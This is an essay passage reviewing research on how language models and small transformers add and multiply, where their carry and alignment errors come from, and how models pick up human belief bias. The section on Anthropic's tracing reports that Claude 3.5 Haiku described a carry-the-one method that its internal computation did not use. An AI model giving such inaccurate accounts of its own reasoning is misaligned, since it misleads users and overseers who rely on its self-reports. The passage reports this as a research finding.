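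Xi Zhang and Xiaolin Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, objected that the researchers had used too few test images for so many units. Some units would seem to prefer a number by chance, and the same test could find "number detectors" in a network with random weights.

In *Visual Number Sense in Untrained Deep Neural Networks*, Gwangsu Kim and colleagues (2021) reported number-sensitive units in a network with random weights. They explained these units by a mechanism rather than by chance. Some units become more active as the number of dots increases, and others become less active. A unit that combines both kinds of signal in the right proportions responds most to a number in between. If they are right, an approximate number sense can arise without natural selection or learning in any network with roughly the right layout. But their result would also be expected if Zhang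 and Wu's criticism is correct, so it matters whether the same units respond most to the same numbers in new images.

A well-designed mind might follow Weber's law if it had a limited capacity to represent numbers. Suppose it has only ten levels of activity to represent the numbers from 1 to 1,000. If the levels are evenly spaced, the first covers 1 to 100, so 3 dots look the same as 90. If each level instead covers a range twice as wide as the one before (1, 2 to 3, 4 to 7, and so on), the mind can tell 3 from 90 but can't tell 600 from 900. The second arrangement is better for an animal choosing between two bushes of berries, because a difference of a few berries matters much more when there are only a few to begin with.

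But the saving is small. Ten units that are either on or off can represent every whole number up to 1,023 exactly, and a computer can have billions of them.

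## How language models add numbers, and where they go wrong

A language model can write a wrong sum even though the processor running it adds almost perfectly, because the processor never adds the numbers in the question. Given 36 + 59, the program turns each token into a long list of numbers, passes these lists through many layers of weights, and ends with a score for every token the model can write. Training adjusted those weights to predict text, and the answer is right only if they give 95 the highest score.

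A language model can get a sum wrong even when the processor running it adds correctly. An accountant makes a similar mistake when he multiplies correctly but uses last year's tax rates. Turing would have called this an error of conclusion. The model can't use the processor's adder to do sums, just as a person can't use the circuits of the retina to do them.

### Two paths to 95

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. It reports that the model uses two parallel paths, rather than a memorised table of sums or the method children learn at school. One path estimates that the answer is about 92. The other uses only the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

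This method can work even with a poor estimate. Any estimate between 90 and 100 gives 95, but an estimate of 89 would give 85, which is off by ten. The path for the last digit relies on something like the memorised addition table that people use for single digits. The same part of the network also became active in texts that never mention addition, for instance where a journal's volume number implied a publication year ending in 5.

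When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The trace showed no such steps. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to add without such guidance. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, so the researchers may have missed other paths.

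### Numbers as positions on circles

Neither path explains how a network represents a number. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) examined three mid-sized models and found that each represents a number partly as a position on several circles. One circle has a period of 10, which means that adding ten to a number brings it back to the same position, so 6, 16 and 36 share a position. The other circles have periods of 2, 5 and 100. The models also represent the number's overall size along a straight line. Combining a circle with a line makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase.

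On a circle with period T, the number a has the coordinates cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T). To add two numbers, the network in effect moves around each circle by the first number and then by the second, like the hand of a clock. The rule cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y gives the new position. For 36 + 59, the circles would show the following.

| Period of the circle | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum |
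|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

To check that the models use these positions, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed one number in a problem, then inserted into the network a description of the original number containing only the nine values that define the helix. In GPT-J, the model they studied most closely, this moved the output back towards the original answer about 86 percent as strongly as inserting the network's complete internal state for that number.

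All three models used the helix, but they still made mistakes. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, Llama 3.1 8B got 98 percent right, GPT-J 80.5 percent and Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent. The helix also described GPT-J's internal state less well for some other tasks, such as dividing by 5.

Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, describes in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* how Llama 3.1 8B uses one set of circles for several tasks. To find the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Goodfire's researchers changed the model's answer by turning the circles, although they had to make the signal many times stronger than normal.

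They suspect that the model needs the small circles because the large one is imprecise. On the circle with period 100, 16 and 17 are only 3.6 degrees apart, but on the circle with period 2 they are on opposite sides. Goodfire compares this imprecision to Weber's law. The comparison is loose, because 96 and 97 are also 3.6 degrees apart, whereas a person's sense of quantity becomes less precise as numbers grow.

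### Carries in an answer that starts on the left

The answer to a longer sum usually takes several tokens, which the model writes from left to right, but carries move from right to left. To write the 4 in 147 + 255 = 402, the model must already have accounted for the carry from the units, which makes the tens produce one too.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann propose in *The Lookahead Limitation* that when language models write a digit of a sum, they look only one column ahead to check for a carry. This is enough to get the first digit of 147 + 293, because 4 + 9 is 13 and the tens will carry whatever the units are. In 147 + 255 the tens add up to 9, so the first digit depends on whether the units carry, and a model that ignores the units can only guess. Three models that write one digit per token made most of their mistakes in such cases. A simple classifier trained on these models' internal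 activity as they wrote the first digit identified the last digit of the answer less than 24 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent for guessing.

The same rule predicts that adding more numbers will be harder, because four numbers can produce a carry from 0 to 3 and more column totals become ambiguous. Accuracy fell roughly as predicted.

For two numbers, however, the predicted share of correct first digits should be about 95 percent if the digits are random, not the 97.4 percent that Baeumel and colleagues give. They treat the 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely, but 10 of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9. Without an example sum in the prompt, Mistral-7B scored 94.0 percent and Gemma-2-2B 92.2 percent, which fits. Gemma-2-9B scored 98.8 percent, far too high for a model that guesses whenever the next column adds up to 9. It must have used some information from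 the last column.

A second account explains how a model could use that information unreliably. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave the model Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They concluded that it represents a carry as a continuous quantity, which they call the carry potential, and then rounds this down to a whole number. In 147 + 255, the carry into the hundreds column comes from 47 + 55 = 102, so the potential is 1.02 and the carry is 1. If internal noise turns 1.02 into 0.99, the model rounds down to 0 and writes 3 instead of 4 as the first digit.

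Errors should therefore be common when the potential is close to a whole number and rare when it is about halfway between two. Wen and colleagues found this pattern and estimated the noise's standard deviation at about 0.05. The table applies that figure to some shorter sums and compares the results with a strict one-column lookahead. The percentages are only illustrative, because the noise probably varies between models and tasks.

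| Sum | Tens column | Carry potential | Wrong first digit, one-column lookahead | Wrong first digit, noisy carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 293 | 13 | 1.40 | 0% | almost 0% |
| 149 + 259 | 9 | 1.08 | 50% | 5% |
| 141 + 252 | 9 | 0.93 | 50% | 8% |
| 147 + 255 | 9 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |

The noisy carry also explains why lookahead is short. When a model adds two numbers, the next column changes the potential in steps of 0.1 and the one after that in steps of 0.01. A third column can contribute at most 0.018, well below the noise.

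The correct digit often remains in the network even when the model writes a wrong one. Wen and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the column sum and the carry potential from the last layer. Replacing digits that did not fit these readings raised the share of correct digits from 86.3 to 89.6 percent. In a related test, they replaced every digit that did not fit, without allowing for noise in the carry. Supplying the true carry raised accuracy from 86.7 to 96 percent, while supplying the true column sum raised it only to 90.5 percent. The model therefore adds the digits within a column quite well but has more trouble with the carry from the column to the right.

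A model that writes the leftmost digit first can still avoid such errors. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained small transformers only on addition, with extra examples of rare, long chains of carries. Networks with two layers reached 99.9999 percent accuracy. They classify each column by whether it always produces a carry, never does, or does so only if it receives one. In 44444 + 55556, the four columns on the left each add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if they receive one. The last column adds up to 10, so it produces a carry that passes through all the others. The network computes this before it writes the first digit. An earlier network with one layer could pass a carry through two columns but not through three or more.

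### Adding numbers of up to 100 digits

In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google tested large commercial models on much longer sums. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they generated 100 pairs of random numbers and asked every model to write just the answer. They counted a reply as correct if any number in it was the right answer.

Accuracy dropped well below 100 percent in every model that could not run code, and most models already made some errors at 20 digits. The decline was uneven, and some models did better at certain lengths than at slightly shorter ones. Most of the wrong answers came from two kinds of mistake.

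| Model | Errors explained by misaligned digits or borderline carries | More common of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | Borderline carries |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | Misaligned digits |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | Misaligned digits |

A model misaligns the digits when it adds two numbers as if one had been shifted sideways. For example, 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but shifting the first number one place to the left makes the sum 5679006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched a shifted sum, which would happen by chance only about once in 50,000 answers. Some other wrong answers were far too long, sometimes running to thousands of digits.

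In a borderline carry error, the model carries from a column that totals 9 or fails to carry from one that totals 10. For example, it might answer 10 + 19 with 39, or 11 + 19 with 20. Only about a fifth of columns have these totals, yet they accounted for far more carry errors than any other columns. Bie and colleagues did not look inside the models, but a noisy carry would produce this pattern, because a column that totals 9 has a carry potential between 0.9 and 1, and one that totals 10 has a potential between 1 and 1.1.

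### What tokens have to do with it

GPT-5 splits numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left, so any one or two digits left over form a shorter token at the end. Its accuracy was noticeably higher when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. In those cases the tokens match the groups that people mark with commas. In 349570 the token 349 stands for 349 thousand, but in 34957 it stands for 349 hundred. This difference could explain why accuracy was lower when digits were left over, though the study shows only a correlation between leftover digits and lower accuracy.

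The typical size of the shift also points to tokens, because it matches the length of one token. Claude Opus 4.1, which appears to group digits in threes as well, most often moved a number by three places. The Gemini models, which seem to read every digit separately, usually moved a number by one place.

Models that read digits one at a time still made alignment errors, and more of them overall than models that read digits in groups of three. Differences in how the two numbers were split cannot explain the errors, because both numbers always had the same length and were split in the same places. Finding the matching digit in a long row of similar digits seems difficult in itself, much as finding the right letter is in the N-back task.

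### How errors grow with length

If a model gets each borderline carry wrong with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all n right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A 75-digit sum typically has 15 borderline carries. If p is 2 percent, the model gets all 15 right in 74 percent of such sums (0.98¹⁵). In a 20-digit sum with four borderline carries, it gets all four right 92 percent of the time.

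Bie and colleagues tested this on problems with exactly 15 borderline carries. They chose p to match each model's overall error rate, then checked whether the first mistake fell where it would if errors were independent. The match was often close, especially for Gemma 3 27B, although several models made fewer mistakes than expected at the last borderline carry.

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) found that a formula of this kind fits poorly when applied to every digit of an answer. They argue that attention also picks up a little from irrelevant tokens, and that this noise builds up with length until it crosses a threshold and produces a wrong token. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and q, which is roughly the number of ways the model could plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, the formula for accuracy on numbers of length c simplifies to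 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

The table compares the two ideas, using an r of 0.0005 for accumulating noise and a 1.2 percent chance of error per digit for independent errors. These values are invented, and were chosen so that both ideas give the same accuracy at 50 digits.

| Digits | Independent errors | Accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | almost 100% |
| 30 | 70% | 89% |
| 50 | 55% | 55% |
| 100 | 30% | 18% |

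When noise accumulates, a model can look perfect on short problems and then get worse quickly as the problems get longer. Raju and Netrapalli tested three models on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts and found that accuracy usually followed their curve. On ordinary addition, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 followed it, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were erratic. When given an explicit method for combining lists of digits, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the curve too. It may have been using different methods for different lengths on ordinary addition, which would also help explain the uneven decline that Bie and colleagues saw.

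The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Bie and colleagues tested independence only for borderline carries, while Raju and Netrapalli counted every error over a range of lengths.

Raju and Netrapalli also observe that writing tokens corrects errors, since the model must choose a definite digit at each step. A slightly imprecise representation of 7 becomes an exact 7, just as a digital circuit restores a weakened pulse. Between tokens, the network works with continuous quantities, and the kind of error that worried von Neumann can build up.

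### Running code, and newer models

Gemini 2.5 Pro with permission to run code was the exception in the Google study. It usually wrote a short program to do the sum, and its accuracy held up much better than the other models'. It still made errors, either because it answered without running a program or because it miscopied the program's result. The model has to copy a 100-digit number token by token.

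The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) tested several newer ones on 44 kinds of number problem, including addition, rounding and converting fractions. On problems of familiar length, GPT-5.4 got 76.6 percent right and Claude Opus 4.6 got 82.2 percent. On longer problems, their scores fell to 40.2 and 50.0 percent.

A long chain of thought greatly helped Gemini 3 add longer numbers. With minimal thinking, its accuracy fell from 92.5 percent on familiar lengths to 63.4 percent on longer ones. With extended thinking, it fell only from 86.4 to 85.0 percent. Ni suggests that the written steps serve as an external working memory for carries and column alignment. Extended thinking used about 21 times as many tokens per problem, however, and made results slightly worse on familiar lengths.

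Later models may do better still. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test updated in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 made no mistakes in 35 multiplications, some with two nine-digit numbers. The sample was small, just seven problems repeated five times. A model that got one answer in twenty wrong would still get a perfect score about one time in six.

### How the mistakes compare with people's

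The player in Turing's game who answered 105621 to 34957 + 70764 failed to carry from the tens to the hundreds. Language models also miss carries, but they would rarely miss this one. The tens column totals 12, and the carry potential is 1.21, well above the threshold of 1. With noise of 0.05, it would fall below 1 only about once in 75,000 attempts. A person who misses a carry has forgotten the 1 they were holding in memory, so it should make little difference whether the column totaled 10 or 12.

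People can also have trouble with borderline columns, because the trouble comes from the order of work. Someone adding on paper from the right knows each carry before needing it, but someone who adds 147 and 255 aloud from the left has to check the units before saying "four hundred" and may well say "three hundred" too soon. People also misalign columns when their handwriting is untidy. Moving a number by three places, however, is an error that comes from the tokens, and a person would have no particular reason to make it.

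Long sums are hard for both people and transformers. A person doing mental arithmetic forgets digits, whereas a transformer still has the digits in its input but makes mistakes in finding or combining them. Writing out the steps helps people, and extended thinking helped Gemini 3 with longer problems in a similar way.

People and models also use approximate quantities differently. Adults mostly don't use their number sense when working out an exact sum. The models that researchers have looked inside use a rough estimate of size to help compute the exact answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku used one to choose between 85 and 95, and Qwen3-4B used one to determine the carries.

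## What a network can compute and what its training finds

When a language model gets a borderline carry wrong, the fault could lie in the transformer architecture or in the method the model learned. For addition, the fault must lie in the method, because small transformers trained only on addition can get practically every sum right. Multiplication is a harder case, and experiments with it show more clearly what goes wrong.

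Researchers distinguish between whether a network design has any setting of its weights that would do a task (expressivity) and whether training reaches such a setting (learnability). Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, warn that expressivity does not guarantee learnability.

A public contest run by the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos separates what a network can compute from what its training finds. Entrants try to build the smallest transformer that can add two 10-digit numbers with at least 99 percent accuracy. In one category, a general training method has to learn the weights from examples. In the other, people may set the weights by hand, which proves that the network can represent addition even if training would never find those weights. AI coding agents produced the first trained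 networks, which had 6,080 and 1,644 weights, and later ones were far smaller. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an AI agent that designed an adder with only five adjustable numbers in eight minutes, for about a dollar. The adder got all 10,010 test sums right, working out each carry from what it had already written.

### Circuits with a fixed number of layers

Longer sums seem to need more steps in a row, since a carry may have to pass through every column. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't take more steps for longer numbers unless it writes some of them out. But a circuit can find all the carries at once. In binary, a column makes a carry if both its digits are 1, and passes on an incoming carry if exactly one of them is. The fourth column from the right therefore receives a carry in three cases:

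- the third column makes one;
- the second makes one and the third passes it on;
- the first makes one and the second and third pass it on.

A separate gate can check each case, and one more can compute whether any of them holds. There are 528 cases for numbers of 32 binary digits, so this circuit needs more gates than the chain of 160 described at the beginning, but only a few layers.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) compares transformers with classes of such circuits. The class AC⁰ contains the tasks that AND, OR and NOT gates can do in a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. Each gate may have any number of inputs, but the number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Adding two numbers is in AC⁰, while multiplying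 them is in TC⁰ but not in AC⁰.

Multiplication is harder because it can be used to count. You can count the 1s in the list 1, 0, 1 by putting a 0 between neighbouring digits, which gives 10001, and multiplying by 10101. The product is 101020101, and its middle digit, 2, is the count. With more 0s in between, this works for lists of any length. A circuit that multiplies could therefore also tell whether most of the digits in a list are 1s, and mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits can't do that.

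What a transformer can compute depends on how precisely it stores its internal numbers. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) works out how large a transformer with a fixed number of layers must be to do arithmetic on n-digit numbers. In the paper, "low precision" means a small, fixed number of binary digits, as in the compressed formats companies use to run models cheaply.

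| Task | Size needed at low precision | Size needed at ordinary precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | Grows as n² | Does not grow |
| Adding many numbers | Grows faster than any power of n | Does not grow |
| Multiplying two numbers | Grows faster than any power of n | Grows as n² |

At ordinary precision, then, a fixed number of layers does not prevent a transformer from multiplying.

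Chain of thought makes transformers more powerful still. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains that each token a model writes becomes part of its input, so a model that writes T intermediate tokens can carry out about T steps in a row. If the number of written steps may grow as a power of the input's length, transformers can solve every problem in the class P, which contains the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps limited in the same way. P is probably larger than TC⁰, but according to Kolaitis and Sengupta nobody had proved this by August 2026. Multiplication doesn't need the extra power, so if written steps help a model learn it, they must help in some other way.

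### Good weights that training misses

A proof that good weights exist does not show how to find them. The usual example is parity, the task of deciding whether a list of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. Transformers can represent parity but consistently fail to learn it for long lists. Changing any single digit changes the answer. Kövér and colleagues proved that, for long enough inputs, the weights that compute such a function take up zero volume in the space of all possible weights, so random starting weights will almost certainly not compute it. This is only part of an explanation, because training then moves the weights. In their experiments, however, the bias towards functions that are insensitive to small changes in the input persisted after training.

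A network can be hard to train even on a trivial task. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) describes an artificial language in which every text is a single symbol repeated to the end. Weights that predict such texts almost perfectly are easy to choose by hand. Yet a transformer with over 100 million weights had increasing difficulty learning the language as the number of symbols rose from 1,024 to 131,072. The paper attributes this to the network's last layer, which passes too little information back to the rest of the network during training.

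### Three ways to teach multiplication

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers and write only the answer, starting with the units digit. They used 80,800 examples for training and 1,000 others for testing.

| Network | Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | Questions and answers only | Under 1% |
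| 12 layers | Questions and answers only | Under 1% |
| 2 layers | Written steps, gradually removed | 100% |
| 2 layers | Questions and answers, plus running sums | 99% |

In the third row, the examples at first included the working, which for 12 × 34 would be 48 + 360 and their sum, 408. After each pass through the examples, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the question and answer were left. In the fourth row, the network never saw any working. It had a second objective, to make the running sum for each column readable from its internal activity.

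The product 4738 × 2956 = 14,005,528 shows what these running sums are. Multiplying each digit of one number by each digit of the other gives 16 partial products. If a₀ is the units digit of the first number, a₁ its tens digit and so on, and b₀, b₁ and so on are the digits of the second, the product aᵢ × bⱼ belongs in column i + j. The running sum for a column is the total of its products plus the carry from the column to its right. Its last digit goes into the answer, and the rest is the next carry. To get the thousands digit, we have to start from the units:

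| Column | Partial products | Carry in | Running sum | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8×6 | 0 | 48 | 8 |
| Tens | 3×6 + 8×5 | 4 | 62 | 2 |
| Hundreds | 7×6 + 3×5 + 8×9 | 6 | 135 | 5 |
| Thousands | 4×6 + 7×5 + 3×9 + 8×2 | 13 | 115 | 5 |

This digit depends on ten pairs of digits, four in its own column and six through the carry. The digit to its left depends on 13 pairs. Bai and colleagues call these long-range dependencies, because the network has to combine digits from all over the question.

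Networks learn addition much more easily when they write the units first. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) points out that each digit of the answer then depends only on two digits and a carry. In its experiments, networks that wrote the answer in the usual order levelled off at just over 85 percent accuracy, while those that started with the units learned to add three-digit numbers perfectly. In multiplication, the digits already written reveal less about the carry. The 5 in the hundreds place does not show that the column came to 135 and that 13 must be carried.

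### Why ordinary training gets stuck

With ordinary training, the two-layer network soon learned the units, the tens and the leading digit, and later the hundreds. It never learned the four digits in between. About 81 percent of its digits were right, but nearly every eight-digit answer had at least one wrong digit, typically one or two. Training for 60 passes instead of 13 made no difference.

Bai and colleagues conclude that the network was stuck in a local optimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves, although much better settings exist. The arithmetic may explain why the middle digits would produce one. Suppose the network has found everything in the thousands column except 3 × 9. Its running sum is 88 instead of 115, and since the missing product could end in almost any digit, the network can hardly predict the 5 any better than before. Ordinary training rewards small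 improvements in prediction, and there is almost nothing to reward until the network has the whole sum. With the running sum as a second objective, each product the network includes reduces its error, so 88 is a better answer than 53, which also leaves out 7 × 5.

Transformers seem to depend on easy gains in the same way when they learn addition. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) found that the order in which they learn the parts of the task follows the statistical signals in the training examples.

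Bai and colleagues found that the network trained on intermediate steps that were gradually removed stored and retrieved partial products. In the first layer, each attention head picked out a pair of digits, and the network kept information about their product at that position. The second layer collected the products needed for each digit of the answer. In the network with ordinary training, changing an early digit of the question did not affect the middle digits of the answer as it should have.

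The failed network had the same architecture as the successful two-layer networks but different weights, which makes this a very clear case of a failure explained by learning. The UChicago Data Science Institute's summary of the work nonetheless describes the failed network as trapped "without an architecture that lets it store and retrieve intermediate information".

"Can't" in the paper's title is still too strong. Bai and colleagues cite an earlier model with two billion weights, which levelled off at 95 percent accuracy, as evidence that size does not solve the problem. But 95 percent is far better than 1 percent. That model came from a different study, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

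### Spaces, grids and steps that are too big

Putting spaces between digits, a much smaller change, also helps. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained a six-layer transformer on a million four-digit multiplications, without written steps or a second objective, and it got 1 percent right. When they wrote 0123 as 0 1 2 3, three networks got 89, 80 and 78 percent right.

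The likely reason is that a transformer computes something at every token, and at a space it has no digit to represent. The network used the space before each digit of the answer to work out that digit's carry. When the researchers replaced the activity at one of these spaces with activity from a problem with a different carry, the digit after the space changed to match the new carry in up to 84 percent of cases. They have not yet ruled out that spaces help merely by giving the network more positions to compute with, and they trained only one network without spaces.

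*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) argues that the long-range dependencies in multiplication come from writing numbers in a line. Wei's network works on a grid that already contains every partial product in binary. At each step, it updates every cell using only that cell and its neighbours, so the products gradually move into one column and the carries pass along it. After training on numbers of two to six binary digits, the 321-weight network multiplied 4,096-digit binary numbers without error in the tests. A transformer given the same grid learned the single step perfectly but failed when it had to repeat the step many times on larger grids.

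This shows how simple the rules of multiplication are, but Wei had already divided the task into steps. The grid pairs up the digits, and the training examples include the correct result of every step, so the network only had to learn the rule for one step.

Each written step also has to be small enough for the network to carry out. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a tiny model that had to multiply 983 by 43. It wrote all six partial products correctly, from 36,000 down to 9, but then had to add them in a single step and wrote 43,992 instead of 42,269. Models trained this way got none of the longer multiplications right, although they had learned the multiplication tables.

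### What wrong products look like

Networks that learn different methods should make different mistakes. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small language models 16,991 multiplication problems, ranging from single-digit numbers to three-digit by four-digit numbers, and let them write only the answer.

| Model | Wrong tens digits that were rightly odd or even | Correct answers |
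|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |

Of the nine wrong digits a model could write, four match the right digit in being odd or even, so guessing would produce a match in about 44 percent of errors in the middle column. Among the 3,542 wrong tens digits that Qwen3.5-2B wrote, the share that matched was far higher. When the right digit was 4, for example, the model was much more likely to write 2 or 6 than 3 or 5. In the two highest columns, though, most of its wrong digits were off by one.

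The pattern would make sense if the models represented numbers as positions on circles, as other models do when adding. Noise that blurs neighbouring digits on a larger circle might leave intact the smallest circle, which separates odd from even. Bolton and colleagues did not look inside the models to check. They found that errors in two-digit multiplication, unlike those in addition, did not cluster around borderline carries, perhaps because the carries in multiplication are larger and more varied.

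Llama and Gemma showed no sign of the pattern. Their accuracy may have been too low for it to appear, but the most accurate model in the table also showed it less strongly than Qwen3.5-2B. Satariyan and colleagues' network made different errors, nearly all of them off by one. Transformers seem to get multiplication wrong in more than one way.

### Training and natural selection as searches

Natural selection and training are both searches that build on small improvements, and neither can be relied on to find an ability that first requires a long series of useless changes. Neurons could form an exact adder of 134 units, and a two-layer transformer can hold a method of multiplication, but in both cases the search left the ability unused. If the comparison is sound, people's poor arithmetic doesn't show that neurons are incapable of doing better, just as Bai and colleagues' first result doesn't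 show that transformers are. But the two searches differ in ways that affect how long a limit is likely to last.

Training is much faster than evolution. Satariyan and colleagues' network changed its weights 100,000 times. The same number of human generations, at 25 years each, would take two and a half million years, and people have had mathematics for only a few thousand years. Each change in training also uses more information, because backpropagation calculates a useful direction for every weight, while natural selection depends only on how many offspring survive.

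Researchers can also change what the search rewards. Selection can produce a complicated organ if the intermediate stages are useful, but half an adder would probably have had no use. Bai and colleagues overcame the same kind of obstacle by rewarding running sums. Sometimes changing the examples is enough. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) studied the task of deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of links. Transformers trained on random networks did perfectly on similar ones but failed on two separate chains, because they had learned a shortcut based on how many links each point has. With better-chosen examples, they learned a method that works.

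The third difference is that researchers may know what they are looking for, but this advantage is limited. Bai and colleagues could reward running sums because they already knew how to multiply, and anyone who knows that could also write an ordinary program to do it. For a task that nobody understands step by step, researchers would not know which intermediate results to reward, and a network might stay at a local optimum for as long as a species would. Putting spaces between digits required less knowledge of the method, so some remedies may still be available for such tasks.

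The comparison is also loose in one respect, because selection produced the human brain but each person learns arithmetic during a lifetime. A network in training therefore resembles a pupil as much as a species. In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) trained a small model on written steps from an Indonesian method for teaching children. It scored above 80 percent on new problems. It relied on the procedure at first but could later retrieve intermediate results without working through the steps, much as children stop counting once they remember the answer.

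### Are networks bad at "lots of addition"?

A transformer can add with only five well-chosen parameters. A commenter on *Could a digital intelligence be bad at math?* was therefore wrong to suggest that neural networks are by nature good at "big messy analog pattern matching" and bad at "doing lots of addition", if the claim is about what networks can compute. It is more accurate as a description of what training finds without help. A reply correctly noted that networks needed engineering effort before they could add, and the same is true of multiplication. In each successful experiment, someone had changed the objective, the examples or the way the numbers were written.

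Taken literally, "lots of addition" comes close to a real limit. Feng and colleagues proved that a low-precision transformer with a fixed number of layers can add two numbers of any length while staying a reasonable size, but it can't do the same for a long enough list of numbers. The limit disappears at ordinary precision, and even a low-precision transformer can avoid it by writing down a running total after each number.

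## What models trained on human text take over from people

A language model trains mostly on text that people wrote, and the examples it trains on help determine which methods it learns. If people often reason badly in writing, a model that learns to predict their writing may learn to reason badly too, even though it has neither biological neurons nor an evolutionary past.

### How predicting text can pass on an error

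People often accept an invalid argument because they believe its conclusion, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. For example, many people accept that if all students read, and some people who read also write essays, then some students write essays. The conclusion is obviously true, but it doesn't follow, because the essay writers might all be people who aren't students. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1983 experiment in which people accepted invalid arguments about 90 percent of the time if the conclusion was believable.

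A hypothetical network trains on written answers to such arguments. Nine in ten of the answers are "valid" and the rest are "invalid". The usual training penalty for each word is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the network assigned to that word. The table shows the average penalty for four possible networks.

| Probability the network gives to "valid" | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3.00 |
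| 50% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.68 |

When most people wrongly call an invalid argument valid, a network trained on their answers predicts them best if it matches their error rate, while one that usually gives the right answer predicts them poorly. If the matching network then always writes the most probable word, it will answer "valid" every time and make the mistake more often than people do.

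Not much text records how people did on logic tests, though, and textbooks print the right answers. Models seem more likely to acquire belief bias indirectly. People mostly argue for things they believe, so in ordinary text a believable conclusion is a good sign that the writer will treat the argument as sound. A network that learned this pattern would show belief bias even if it had never read a mistaken verdict. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the human bias might also come from simple learning about the world. If so, people and models would share the bias because they had learned from similar material, without either copying the other.

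### Belief bias inside a language model

Lampinen and colleagues gave people and several language models the same newly written logic problems. Both groups judged arguments more accurately when the believable answer was also the correct one. They also tended to do worse on the same individual problems, even among problems of the same type. On very easy problems, such as working out what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, believability had no measurable effect on either group's accuracy.

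For *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi built 1,280 short arguments from sets of related words such as "labradors", "dogs" and "canines". Half the conclusions were true in the real world and half were false. One valid argument starts from the premises that all canines are cats and all canines are dogs, and concludes that some dogs are cats. The table shows how often two models judged validity correctly when they answered at once and when they wrote out their reasoning.

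| Argument | Conclusion | Qwen2.5-32B, at once | Qwen2.5-32B, with steps | Qwen3-14B, at once | Qwen3-14B, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | True | 100% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Valid | False | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid | True | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| Invalid | False | 98.0% | 100% | 97.1% | 99.9% |

When the models didn't write out their reasoning, the first was on average 35 percentage points more accurate if truth and validity agreed than if they conflicted, and the second was 21 points more accurate. Writing out the reasoning cut the gap to less than 10 points for the first model and less than 2 points for the second.

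The models resemble people only in part. In the 1983 experiment, people were more likely to accept a bad argument for a believable conclusion than to reject a good argument for an unbelievable one. Both Qwen models made the second mistake more often than the first, and Qwen3-14B made it about four times as often.

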